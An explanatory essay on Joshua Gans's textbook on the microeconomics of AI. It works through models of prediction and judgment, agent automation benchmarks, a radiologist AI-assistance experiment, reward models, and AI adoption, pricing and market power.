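# Joshua Gans's The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence

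## What the book is and why it treats AI as prediction

*The Microeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* is a textbook by Joshua Gans, a professor of strategic management at the University of Toronto. MIT Press published it on 9 December 2025. Gans treats AI as a technology that makes prediction cheaper, and asks how cheaper prediction affects firms' decisions, the markets where they buy and sell AI, and public policy.

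The book has 434 pages and 22 chapters. The first two chapters give background on AI's economic impact and on machine learning, in which computers find patterns in example data. The next five cover demand: the value of a prediction, its substitutes, its complements, automation, and what Gans calls system effects. Only two chapters cover supply, both about data, and five cover pricing. The remaining eight cover policy, including market power, privacy, misinformation, and the regulation of adoption. Gans focuses on firms and industries and mostly leaves aside economy-wide effects on employment and productivity.

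Gans's textbook is for people who already know some economics. Jean Tirole, the 2014 Nobel laureate in economics, recommends it to scholars and to graduate and advanced undergraduate students, and Catherine Tucker of MIT recommends it to trained economists. The claims here about the book's scope and approach are based on its contents list, the publisher's description and a *Book review* by the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy (2026). The definitions and models come from Gans's papers on the same subjects, and the textbook's versions may differ in detail.

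Gans had been developing the approach for years with two Toronto colleagues, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb. Their first book, *Prediction Machines* (2018), told managers that the recent progress in AI amounted to a fall in the price of prediction, and that cheaper prediction makes the things people use alongside it (data, judgment, the ability to act) more valuable. Their second, *Power and Prediction* (2022), addressed why the gains were arriving so slowly. It argued that adding a prediction to an existing process changes little, and that the large gains come when an organisation redesigns a whole system of decisions around it, which shifts power between the people involved.

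### Prediction, judgment and a refused card

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), a paper from between the two books, sets out the vocabulary most clearly. It defines prediction as "the ability to take known information to generate new information". The new information need not concern the future, so identifying a face in a photograph counts as prediction. A decision is the choice of one action, x, from a set of possible actions. The payoff, written u(x, θ), depends on both the action and the state, θ, a fact about the world that the decision-maker does not know. A prediction is a signal, s, that changes how likely each state seems to the decision-maker, who then picks the x with the highest expected payoff given s.

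So far this is ordinary statistical decision theory, which assumes that the decision-maker knows the function u from the start. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption. In their account, somebody has to spend time and effort working out what each action would be worth in each state. They call this work judgment and assume that only people can do it.

Their example is credit card fraud. A bank must approve or refuse a payment. If it were certain whether the payment was honest, it would only need to know which action is better in each case: approve an honest payment and refuse a fraudulent one. When it is unsure, it also needs to know how bad each kind of mistake is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that approving an honest payment earns the bank $2, approving a fraudulent one loses it $100, and refusing an honest customer costs it c dollars in annoyance and lost business.

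| | Payment is honest | Payment is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +$2 | −$100 |
| Refuse | −$c | $0 |

If p is the predicted probability of fraud, approving is better when 2(1 − p) − 100p is greater than −c(1 − p), which works out as p below (2 + c)/(102 + c). With c at $5 the bank should refuse any payment whose fraud risk is above about 6.5%. With c at $20 the cut-off rises to about 18%. A payment with a predicted risk of 10% is therefore one to refuse in the first case and one to approve in the second, on exactly the same prediction. No quantity of data on past fraud reveals c. Someone at the bank has to find out, or decide, how much an insulted customer matters. (How the cost of that work changes the value of a better forecast is the subject of the formal model in the next section.)

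### Information, or a better machine

Economists usually model a new technology differently, using a production function, which relates the labour and equipment a firm uses to its output. Kasy explains that AI then appears as a shift in that function, which raises what some workers can produce in an extra hour and lowers it for others. This leads to questions about wages, polarisation and automation. The spreadsheet fits this pattern well. Agrawal and colleagues recall that it took over the bookkeeper's work of recalculating accounts by hand and made accountants and analysts much more productive.

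Kasy grants that the production-function approach has served labour economists well, but points out that nothing in it is specific to AI. Other machines, such as forklifts, also shift production functions. Gans instead models AI as a source of information about an unknown state, which gives him results that are hard to reach with the other approach. For instance, information can replace insurance, because someone who knows whether a loss is coming has less reason to insure against it. In the bank's case, a labour economist would ask how many fraud analysts the software replaces, while Gans's approach focuses on how many payments the bank now gets right and what else it should change as a result.

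### Does a chatbot predict?

A language model is literally a prediction device, though the word "prediction" fits fraud scores and medical scans more obviously than it fits a system that writes essays. During its initial training, the model processes enormous amounts of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training procedure adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the piece that actually came next. To write, the system picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because it uses known text to produce new text, it meets Agrawal and colleagues' 2019 definition of prediction, which they wrote before ChatGPT existed.

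Chatbots fit the definition of AI as prediction better than they fit the model. The model concerns predictions about the state of the world, and it is hard to name the state that a chatbot predicts when it drafts a letter of complaint. One could say that it predicts what a competent writer would write. That works, but the draft is then both the prediction and most of the action, so there is largely no longer a separate step in which a person receives a signal and then chooses what to do.

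The publisher's description goes further than the definition, calling recent advances in AI "exclusively advances in statistical techniques for prediction" and adding that this is well recognised. If prediction means turning known information into new information, the claim is nearly empty, because a pocket calculator does that too. Agrawal and colleagues seem to mean learning from data, since they exclude the rule-based AI of the 1960s and 1970s, in which experts wrote rules for a program to follow.

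On that narrower reading, "exclusively" is too strong because of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. Developers now use it heavily after the next-word stage, with scores that come from human ratings or from automatic checks such as whether a program passes its tests. Agrawal and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the tools that predict outcomes. That is fair for the versions that estimate the score each action will earn, but other versions directly adjust the rule for choosing actions, so they produce a way of behaving rather than a prediction. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues also wrote that recent developments "overwhelmingly" affect the cost of prediction, which is more accurate than "exclusively" but describes the field before agents.

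### Kasy's objection

Kasy calls the book an impressive achievement and an excellent introduction to how microeconomists think about AI. His main complaint is that its models, though more specific than a production function, are still far from machine learning itself, which he thinks contains a lot that economists could use. One of his examples is the research on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the data and computing power that go into it. These laws are in effect estimates of the production function for AI, which economists would otherwise have to guess.

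His other example is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes what an algorithm produces. Kasy cites proofs that algorithms can meet this guarantee on many learning problems with essentially no loss of performance. A person therefore risks very little by contributing data, so firms can persuade people to share it for little in return. Refusing also gains a person very little, because the system learns almost the same things from everybody else. Kasy concludes that such spillovers between people are inherent in machine learning, since it works by finding patterns across them.

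The fundamental objection is about decisions. According to a profile by the Stone Center (2025), a research centre at the City University of New York, Kasy defines AI as "the construction of systems for automated decision-making to maximize some measurable reward". An engineer specifies an objective, a set of possible actions and a source of information, and the algorithm then chooses among the actions. Typically, Kasy writes, there is no human in the loop, whereas Gans focuses on human decision-makers who receive a signal.

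Part of this objection is about terminology. In Kasy's formal sense even a fraud score is a decision, because the algorithm picks the number that minimises its expected error, though a bank employee may still take every important step afterwards. This uses "decision" about as broadly as the 2019 definition uses "prediction". The objection is stronger when applied to systems that carry out long jobs by themselves, and the evidence on those systems has changed quickly.

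### Agents that finish the job

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, which are systems that can take many steps in a row using software tools, on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed. The projects came from fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. They had taken an average of 28.9 hours each, and the median price was $200. The agents received the client's brief and input files and had to deliver finished work. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects, a share called the automation rate.

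By mid-2026 the figure had risen to 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise came from a better set-up, which allowed up to 24 hours per project and provided more than 30 professional applications. Anthropic published *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), the company's published comparisons put Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, against roughly 21% for both its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

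Hinchcliffe rightly warns against reading this as 41.3% of jobs. Models also do worse on other tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. But the trend is enough to support Kasy's point. One project in the index is to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, given only a recorded voiceover. An agent that completes it has chosen what to draw, in what order and for how long, without a person weighing each choice, so it would be odd to describe this work as a signal that helps a human decide.

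### Who supplies the payoffs

Gans could reasonably reply that a system made up of predictions can still act. Agrawal and colleagues made this point in 2019, citing self-driving vehicles as a case where prediction had made full automation possible. Kasy himself credits the book with clarifying the trade-off between full automation and keeping a human in the loop. The theory needs a source for the payoffs, and a person can supply them in advance. For a car, engineers decide beforehand how much a late arrival matters compared with a risk to a pedestrian.

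The Remote Labor Index supports this reply more than a reader would guess from its headline number. The professional who had done each job supplied the brief, so it contained everything needed to finish the work, and Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required interaction with a human. An agent starts after a client has worked out what they want and somebody has written it down, and people then decide whether the result is acceptable. The index measures how much of the work between those two points an agent can do, but provides almost no evidence on whether an agent could have found out what the client wanted.

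Something similar seems to be happening at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise. We would expect this if judgment gains value as prediction gets cheaper, but Anthropic is an AI company studying itself, and its hiring managers mean more by "judgment" than the payoffs in Gans's model.

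The weaker part of the reply is the assumption that only people can judge. Agrawal and colleagues argued that, outside simple closed settings, an AI could not infer a utility function that resides with humans. The Center for AI Safety has since built an automated judge to decide whether a client would accept an agent's work. It passed far too many projects (17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators), but it ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center attributes the errors mainly to poor skill with professional software, which better models may fix. If so, the client's wishes would still be the ones that count, but part of what the 2019 paper calls judgment would be a prediction problem, because one can predict what a client will value from what clients have valued before.

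Kasy considers the most neglected question to be whose payoffs the system pursues. For example, companies typically design the algorithms that rank posts and search results to maximise engagement and, in the end, advertising revenue, while the public may worry about democracy and mental health. Those payoffs may be exactly right for the company, so the conflict need not come from a misjudgment by the engineers. Kasy argues more generally that the basic conflicts over AI are between people with different interests, which David Autor (2026), an economist at MIT, thinks is almost self-evidently correct. Gans's framework can describe such a conflict as a harm that falls on someone other than the decision-maker, and his policy chapters deal with several harms of that kind. But u(x, θ) is always somebody's payoff, and improving the prediction or judgment doesn't settle whose it should be.

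## Prediction, judgment and the value of a better forecast

The card-fraud example showed that a bank cannot use a fraud score well until it knows what its mistakes cost. Working out those costs takes time, so the value of a forecast depends partly on how quickly someone can do it. Agrawal and colleagues built their 2019 model to study this dependence.

### A safe option and a risky one

The decision-maker in the model chooses between a safe action, which is worth S whatever happens, and a risky one. The world can be in one of two states, and in each the risky action is worth either a high amount, R, or a low amount, r. At the start, the decision-maker knows only that the chance of R is v. Prediction reveals which state will occur, and judgment reveals whether the risky action is worth R or r in a given state.

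To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a family can either rent the same cottage as every year, which is worth 6 to them in any weather, or try a walking holiday in the mountains. The week has a 55% chance of being dry and will otherwise be wet. The walking holiday is worth 10 if they enjoy walking in that week's weather and 0 if they don't. At first, they think there is a 50% chance they would enjoy it in dry weather and, separately, a 50% chance they would enjoy it in wet weather, since some people like walking in the rain but not in the sun.

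Without a forecast or any further thought, the family values the mountains at 5 on average, so it takes the cottage and gets 6. A perfect weather forecast alone adds nothing, because a family that knows it will rain but doesn't know whether it would enjoy walking in the rain still values the mountains at 5.

Now suppose that the family has no forecast but can work out its tastes instantly. There is a one in four chance that it would enjoy the mountains in both kinds of weather, so it goes and gets 10. If it would enjoy them only when dry, going is worth 5.5 on average, less than the cottage. Judgment alone therefore gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With a forecast as well, the family goes whenever it would enjoy the coming weather, which happens half the time. Its average rises to 8, so the forecast, which was worthless before, is now worth 1.

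### When judgment takes time

Judgment usually takes time. Agrawal and colleagues assume that each period of thought has some chance, λ, of producing an answer, and that a payoff received one period later is worth a fraction, δ, of the same payoff today. The quality of judgment, called q here, is the average share of a payoff's value that remains after the wait. It equals λ/(1 − (1 − λ)δ) and runs from 0 to 1. If the family has a 50% chance of settling the question each week, and each week's delay reduces the holiday's value by 10%, q is about 0.91.

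| Quality of judgment (q) | Best payoff without a forecast | Best payoff with a forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 6.00 | 6.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 6.19 | 7.20 | 1.01 |
| 0.97 | 6.67 | 7.76 | 1.09 |
| 1.00 | 7.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

A family with a forecast only has to think about the weather that is coming. Its payoff is then 8q, which exceeds the cottage's once q is above 0.75. Without a forecast, thinking isn't worth the delay until q reaches about 0.87. Between those two points, better judgment helps only the family with a forecast, so the forecast's value rises quickly. Above 0.87, the family without a forecast thinks about dry weather, the more likely kind, and goes if it would enjoy that. Its payoff is then 6.875q, which still grows more slowly than 8q, so the forecast's value keeps rising with q, and prediction and judgment are complements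 whenever q is above 0.75.

Once q passes about 0.97, judgment is so quick that the family without a forecast considers both kinds of weather. It thinks about dry weather first and, if the answer is encouraging, about wet weather too, so its payoff becomes 4q² + 3q. Because it now relies on judgment twice, it gains more from any further improvement in judgment than the family with a forecast does. Prediction and judgment are therefore substitutes in this range, and the value of the forecast falls from 1.09 to 1.00 as q rises further.

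Agrawal and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for other numbers if the safe action is the default and a person who finds the risky action good in only one state would still not choose it without a forecast. The range over which prediction and judgment are substitutes depends on the odds of each kind of weather. If dry and wet weather were equally likely, substitution would begin at a q of about 0.94, and if dry weather had a probability of 60%, there would be no substitution. They also think that prediction and judgment are more naturally complements. When a situation has many possible states, one action is rarely best in all of them, so someone without a forecast gains little from careful thought and tends to choose a default.

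The model leaves out learning from experience. The decision-maker forgets the payoffs after every choice, whereas a real family would remember whether it liked the mountains. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of their results still hold when the decision-maker accumulates experience.

### Forecasts in place of precautions

People who can't predict something often take precautions against it. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) study two kinds. Protection makes a bad outcome less likely, as fire-resistant building materials do. Insurance, in their broad sense, reduces the harm when a bad outcome happens, so a sprinkler counts as insurance. Both make it easier to follow a rule, which is to take the same action every time. With a prediction, people can instead make a decision, choosing their action based on the predicted state.

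Suppose a commuter always takes the motorway, which is the faster road on 70% of days. Leaving at six in the morning is protection, because it raises that figure to 80%. Keeping the first hour of work free of meetings is insurance, because it makes a late arrival less harmful. An on-time arrival is worth 100 and a late one is worth 0, or 40 with the free hour. A traffic app picks the faster road on 85% of days.

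The app raises the average from 70 to 85 for a commuter with no precautions, but only from 88 to 91 for one who already has both, leaving aside what the precautions cost. If the nuisance of checking the app every morning outweighs that gain of 3, the careful commuter will ignore it. Agrawal and colleagues point out that successful precautions can even hide the uncertainty that a prediction would address. For example, airports full of shops make waiting more pleasant, so better predictions of queues seem less valuable.

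A commuter who follows the app and can change the precautions has no reason to leave at six, because being on time now depends only on how often the app is right. How much the commuter needs the free hour depends on the app's accuracy. With an app that is right on 85% of days, the commuter is late less often than before and needs the free hour less. An app that is right on only 75% of days might still be worth using because it allows a later start, but the commuter would be late on 25% of days instead of 20% and would need the free hour more. The general result is that switching from rules to decisions always reduces protection, but reduces insurance only if the predictions are good enough.

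### What radiologists did with better predictions

All of these calculations assume that people use the prediction correctly. If they do, a better prediction can't make anyone's decisions worse on average. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for 227 professional radiologists. The researchers first issued the study in 2023 and revised it in August 2026.

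The radiologists examined chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw the X-rays alone, with the AI's estimated probability for each condition, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each condition, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, so accuracy here means agreement with those specialists.

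Some radiologists saw each patient only once. Others assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so they would not remember the AI's answer. A third group assessed each patient without the AI and then with it.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best statistical combination of a radiologist's opinion and the AI's would have scored 0.88. The radiologists moved about 18% of the way towards the AI's estimates, but on average their accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their errors by 4%.

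Gains and losses roughly cancelled in the average. Seeing the AI's estimate helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but they did worse with it when the AI was unsure. The estimate also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, while those already confident that nothing was wrong did worse after seeing it.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same image. Giving good advice too little weight only loses some of its benefit, because the person still moves in the right direction, but treating it as independent can make a decision worse. Suppose a condition starts at even odds, and a radiologist and an AI each put it at 60% because of the same shadow on the X-ray. The probability should stay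 near 60%, but someone who treats the two estimates as independent will arrive at 69%.

Given these mistakes, it was best to send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists combined the information correctly, having them work with the AI would be best for many more patients, so better training might change the conclusion. But it may be hard to know whom to train. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, who could not predict the effect of AI assistance from a radiologist's characteristics or initial performance.

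CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only the image, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate medical AI is now. The findings about how radiologists used its estimates are harder to dismiss, because about 60% of them had used AI tools before, all of them looked at fifty example X-rays with the AI's estimates before they started, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. In the holiday example, perfect judgment made a forecast worth 1, whereas the AI's estimates contained valuable information but their average benefit to the radiologists who received them was about zero.

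### Machines that learn what people prefer

The model's other strong assumption is that only people can judge, yet chatbot developers now routinely train systems to predict human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers train a second system, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it close to its original behaviour.

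A reward model is therefore a prediction machine for human judgment. It generalises from the choices of whoever made the comparisons, so it doesn't work out what a particular user wants. People still supply the examples, but no one has to evaluate each new answer, so the assumption no longer holds in its strict form.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares building preferences into an algorithm's training with applying them afterwards. For example, if a false alarm in a medical screening programme costs 4 and a missed case costs 6, the programme should follow up a patient when the probability of disease is above 4/(4 + 6), or 40%. Developers can train the system to estimate probabilities as accurately as possible and then apply this cut-off, or they can penalise missed cases more heavily than false alarms during training, so that the output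 already reflects the costs.

If learning were free, the two methods could lead to the same decisions. Gans shows that they lead to different decisions when data and computing power are limited. Under his conditions, building in the costs weakens the incentive to learn fine distinctions, so the system's estimates bunch around the average. Suppose that the average risk is 30%, and that accurate training would divide patients equally into groups with risks of 10% and 50%. The programme follows up the second group, and mistakes cost 1.3 per patient. If the estimates instead bunch at 25% and 35%, nobody reaches the cut-off and the cost rises to 1.8. Moving the cut-off wouldn't fix this, because the system hasn't learned to separate patients into the 10% and 50% groups.

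Gans proves that, under these conditions, keeping preferences out of training is at least as good as building them in for every decision that relies on the probabilities. But whether the conditions hold for the common method of weighting errors differently depends on how developers scale the weights. With some scalings, building in preferences could make the system learn more.

Designers might build preferences into a prediction tool because people find probabilities hard to use. Gans shows that this is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses, and he cites the radiology experiment as evidence that such difficulties matter. The experiment supports this only partly, because his model assumes that people can always ignore the tool and that anyone who uses it does so correctly. In the model, a tool may therefore go unused, but it can't mislead anyone. The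 radiologists used the AI's estimates, spent only about 4% longer on each case, and did worse on some cases as a result. A simpler output might save them effort, but they could still count the same evidence twice. Gans also notes that designers can often keep the accurate training and simplify only what the user sees, for example by showing a recommendation instead of a probability.

Gans applies similar reasoning to chatbots. When everyone wants the same thing and the reward model measures it well, training on human feedback improves the answers. When users want different things, strong training towards one mix of helpfulness, caution and style makes the chatbot less useful to people who prefer a different mix. Errors in the reward model also matter more as training gets stronger, because the chatbot produces more of whatever the reward model overrates. He advises applying preferences at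 the moment of choice when that is practical, and building them in when it isn't.

### If evaluation becomes cheap

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, considers what might happen if machines could evaluate things at very low cost. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, returns a decision (such as whether a document passes a check) with a probability attached, instead of writing text. It is named after William Stanley Jevons, the economist associated with the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. Hill hypothesizes that evaluation could follow this pattern. A firm might check all of its transactions instead of a tenth of them, or assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three.

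Hill presents this as something to test, and the evidence that Jev is cheap comes from its maker. If he is right, cheap evaluation would act like a rise in q in the holiday example. Forecasts would first become more valuable, then slightly less valuable as judgment became close to instant.

That comparison requires evaluation and judgment to be the same thing, but Hill argues that they differ. Evaluation applies a criterion, while judgment includes deciding which criteria matter. Somebody must also have the authority to act on the result. A machine can check every contract for a required clause without establishing that the firm should require it. The reward model is limited in a similar way, because it extends preferences that people have already expressed.

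Cheap evaluation could create more work for people. A firm that checks 1,000 of its 10,000 payments and refers 5% of those to an employee creates 50 reviews. If it checks all 10,000 and refers only 2%, it creates 200. More machine opinions also don't always provide much more evidence. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. A manager who treats their agreement as nine independent opinions repeats the radiologists' mistake on a larger scale.

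### Whose judgment counts

People can also disagree about the payoffs. Suppose the hospital in the screening example pays for follow-up tests, and puts the cost of a false alarm at 6 and that of a missed case at 4. Its cut-off is then 60%, while the patients' is still 40%. If a patient's risk is 50%, the patient will want the test and the hospital will not, even though they agree on the risk and neither has misjudged its own interests.

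Kasy finds that Gans's book neglects such conflicts. In Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), he proposes addressing them through shared democratic control, which gives the people affected by an algorithm's decisions a say over its objectives. By that standard, a reward model that perfectly predicted its raters' choices could still encode the wrong objective, because the raters may not be the people affected.

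Gans's advice to keep preferences out of training would help here, because it leaves the disputed cut-off as a separate number that outsiders can inspect and the hospital can change without retraining the system. He makes the same argument about fairness rules, which differ between places and change over time. Kasy is asking for more than this, since publishing the 60% cut-off tells patients how the hospital will decide but gives them no influence over the decision.

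## Adoption, pricing and market power

A firm's many decisions depend on one another. A better forecast for one decision can make another turn out worse, because people elsewhere in the firm had relied on the first staying the same.

### When one decision starts to vary

In *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) model a shop where one employee decides what to recommend to each customer and another decides what to stock. Without a forecast of what each customer wants, the first employee always recommends the bestseller and the second always stocks it, so they never need to talk. With a forecast, the recommendation varies by customer, but the second employee doesn't see it and can do no better than keep stocking the bestseller.

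The damage depends on how valuable each decision is without the other, which Agrawal and colleagues call modularity. Their example of a modular shop is Amazon, where a customer may accept a product that isn't ideal because it is in stock and easy to order. Stitch Fix, which sends its customers clothes, is much less modular, because customers return whatever they don't like.

As an invented example, suppose the bestseller suits half of all customers. In the modular shop, a right recommendation earns 4 and having the recommended item in stock earns 3, whether or not the other decision was right. The linked shop earns 10 if both decisions are right and nothing otherwise.

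| | Modular shop | Linked shop |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Forecast only | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Forecast, and the employees talk | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The forecast alone adds little to the modular shop and nothing to the linked one, because half of the improved recommendations are for items that aren't in stock. If having the item in stock earned 5 instead of 3, the forecast would reduce the modular shop's earnings from 7 to 6.5. In the last row, the first employee sends a message, at a cost of 1, whenever the recommendation isn't the bestseller. With these messages, the linked shop gains far more than the modular one.

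This is a formal version of the claim in *Power and Prediction* that the large gains come from redesigning a whole system. It assumes that the forecast is perfect and that the right stock arrives as soon as someone asks for it. A shop that orders its clothes months ahead would gain less from communication.

### Forecasting demand in a competitive market

Competition usually spreads a cost-saving technology. Adopters produce more, the price falls, and other firms lose money until they adopt too. Gans (2022) argues in *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* that this needn't happen with AI that forecasts demand, because firms benefit from it partly by producing less when demand is weak.

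In Gans's model, many small firms take the market price as given. They hire workers before they know demand, and their equipment is fixed in the short run. In his worked example, labour and equipment have equal shares in production, and weak and strong demand are equally likely. With prices rescaled to dollars, the price without AI is $5 when demand is weak and $15 when it is strong. If a single firm can use AI to foresee demand, it halves its output when demand is weak and raises it by half when demand is strong, and its average profit rises by 25%.

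If every firm does this, the price varies only between $6.67 and $13.33, and profits are only 11% above their original level. The forecast becomes less valuable as more firms adopt it because their adjustments smooth out the price changes that made it useful.

The average price stays at $10 in this example, so adoption neither helps nor harms the firms that go without. In general, the effect depends on labour's share. When the share is below half, output is hard to expand quickly, so adopters cut production in weak periods by more than they raise it in strong ones. The average price rises, and non-adopters profit without buying the forecast. When the share is above half, the average price falls and non-adopters lose. Consumers can lose if the share is below a third. Otherwise they gain, even where the average price rises, because the extra output comes when they value it most.

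Gans concludes that if the forecast is worthwhile for the first adopter, every firm will adopt it when labour's share is half or more, but too few will adopt it for the industry's own good when the share is lower. Both conclusions seem to overlook the loss that each adopter causes to the other adopters. In his own example, labour's share is exactly half, yet his formulas imply that only half of the firms will adopt a forecast that costs 16% of a firm's original profit.

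Non-adopters may also learn from wages. Firms that foresee strong demand hire more workers, which pushes wages up, and other firms can take higher wages as a sign of a good period ahead. This sign is unreliable because wages also rise when workers are scarce, but it becomes clearer as more firms adopt.

In the long run, the extra profit attracts investment in equipment, and average prices fall whatever labour's share is. In the example, the average price drops from $10 to about $9.49 if the forecast is free.

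### Forecasting demand under monopoly

A free and perfect forecast never makes a monopolist worse off. In *AI Adoption in a Monopoly Market*, Gans (2022) shows that the forecast's effect on customers depends on what the firm could adjust without it.

Suppose a T-shirt seller pays $2 per shirt. At a price of P dollars, it can sell 1,000 − 100P shirts in a quiet week and 2,000 − 100P in a busy one, and the two kinds of week are equally likely. If it makes shirts to order, it sets the price in advance and then makes as many as people order. If it makes them for stock, it produces first and sets the price once it sees demand. With a forecast, it can choose both price and quantity in advance. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

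| | Made to order | Made for stock | With a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, quiet / busy week | $8.50 / $8.50 | $5 / $12 | $6 / $11 |
| Sales, quiet / busy week | 150 / 1,150 | 500 / 800 | 400 / 900 |
| Average weekly profit | $4,225 | $4,450 | $4,850 |
| Average consumer surplus | $3,363 | $2,225 | $2,425 |

The firm that made shirts to order uses the forecast mainly to charge more when demand is high. Its customers lose about $938 a week, more than the $625 the firm gains. The firm that made shirts for stock used to produce 800 every week, and in quiet weeks it threw away 300 to keep the price up. A forecast ends this waste, so both the firm and its customers gain.

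If many competing firms sold the same shirts, the forecast would raise consumer surplus by $1,250 a week. So customers do better from AI adoption under competition, although Gans notes that competing firms may be slower to adopt. He also concludes that a regulator can't tell whether a monopolist's adoption of AI will hurt its customers without knowing how the firm set prices and output beforehand.

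### What a seller of predictions can charge

The price of a prediction depends on the buyer's judgment as well as the prediction's quality. In the holiday example, a weather forecast was worth 0.40 to a family with a judgment quality of 0.80 and 1.01 to a family with a judgment quality of 0.90. Suppose there are equal numbers of each type, the seller can't tell them apart, and supplying another forecast costs nothing. For every two families, one of each type, a price of 0.40 earns 0.80 because both buy, while a price of 1.01 earns 1.01 because only the family with better judgment buys. The seller therefore charges 1.01, and the families with weaker judgment go without the forecast even though it would cost nothing to supply them.

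The higher price is better as long as the families with stronger judgment make up at least 40% of the market. But if the seller could raise the weaker families' judgment to 0.85, the forecast would be worth 0.80 to them, and the seller would earn 1.60 per pair by selling to everyone at that price. An AI company may therefore profit from helping its customers work out what they want, even if it doesn't charge for the help.

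In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), buyers learn from experience and remember what they find out. They can judge an option in a given state only if they know that state has arrived, so they need predictions to learn.

Suppose the families go on holiday repeatedly, and dry and wet weeks are equally likely. A quarter of the families eventually learn that they enjoy the mountains in any weather. They cancel the forecast because they no longer need it, and gain 4 per holiday compared with the cottage. Another quarter learn that they never enjoy the mountains, and also cancel. The remaining half enjoy the mountains in only one kind of weather, so they keep subscribing and gain an average of 2 per holiday.

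The families gain an average of 2 per holiday. The seller can collect at most 2 from each of the half who still subscribe, which averages 1 across all the families. It gets nothing more from the families who gained the most, because what they learned has replaced the product.

The subscription price has to be somewhat below 2 in any case, because a family that has just learned it dislikes the mountains in dry weather must still think it worth paying to learn about wet weather. Agrawal and colleagues show that a patient enough seller will keep the price low enough for such families to stay. A large upfront fee would capture more of the value, but buyers may not believe the seller's promise to keep supplying good predictions afterwards. The problem should be smaller where circumstances keep changing, since buyers then never finish learning.

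### Three markets and the trade in data

The discussion so far has covered a seller without rivals. In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) surveys what determines whether rivals appear, and distinguishes the markets for training data, input data and predictions. The survey appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

A new firm needs training data before it can sell anything. An established firm could share its data without losing it, but usually has a good reason to refuse. Suppose the established firm earns 10 a year alone, but it and a rival would earn 3 each if they competed. The rival would pay at most 3 a year for the data, while selling it would cost the established firm 7. Gans (2024), in slides on the survey, describes this as a fear of creative destruction. Selling data to a firm in an unrelated market is easier because the buyer wouldn't compete with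 the seller.

Input data affects how hard existing firms compete, while training data affects whether new ones can enter. For example, two delivery companies might each know about demand in their own half of a city. Economists have found that rivals sometimes share such information voluntarily. They share more if they commit to it before seeing the data than if they can decide afterwards, and they share less when they have more market power.

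Gans's main example of a market for predictions is advertising. Suppose a platform can tell which of four products a user wants. Each advertisement is then worth four times as much, but an advertiser needs only a quarter as many. Accurate targeting doesn't change the revenue of a platform with plenty of advertising space, but it more than doubles the revenue of one with room for only one advertisement per eight users. Having more sellers can also raise prices. When several firms each hold part of the information an advertiser needs, each adds its own mark-up, and the total can exceed what a single seller would charge.

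In this account, trade in data determines how long a firm's lead lasts. According to *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence (Gans, 2024/2026)*, a summary on progress.org, market power is temporary where firms can buy data from one another, because a rival can buy the data it needs to catch up. Where they can't, the leader's advantages in training and input data build up. Gans calls the operation of data markets "a key factor", so other factors may matter too.

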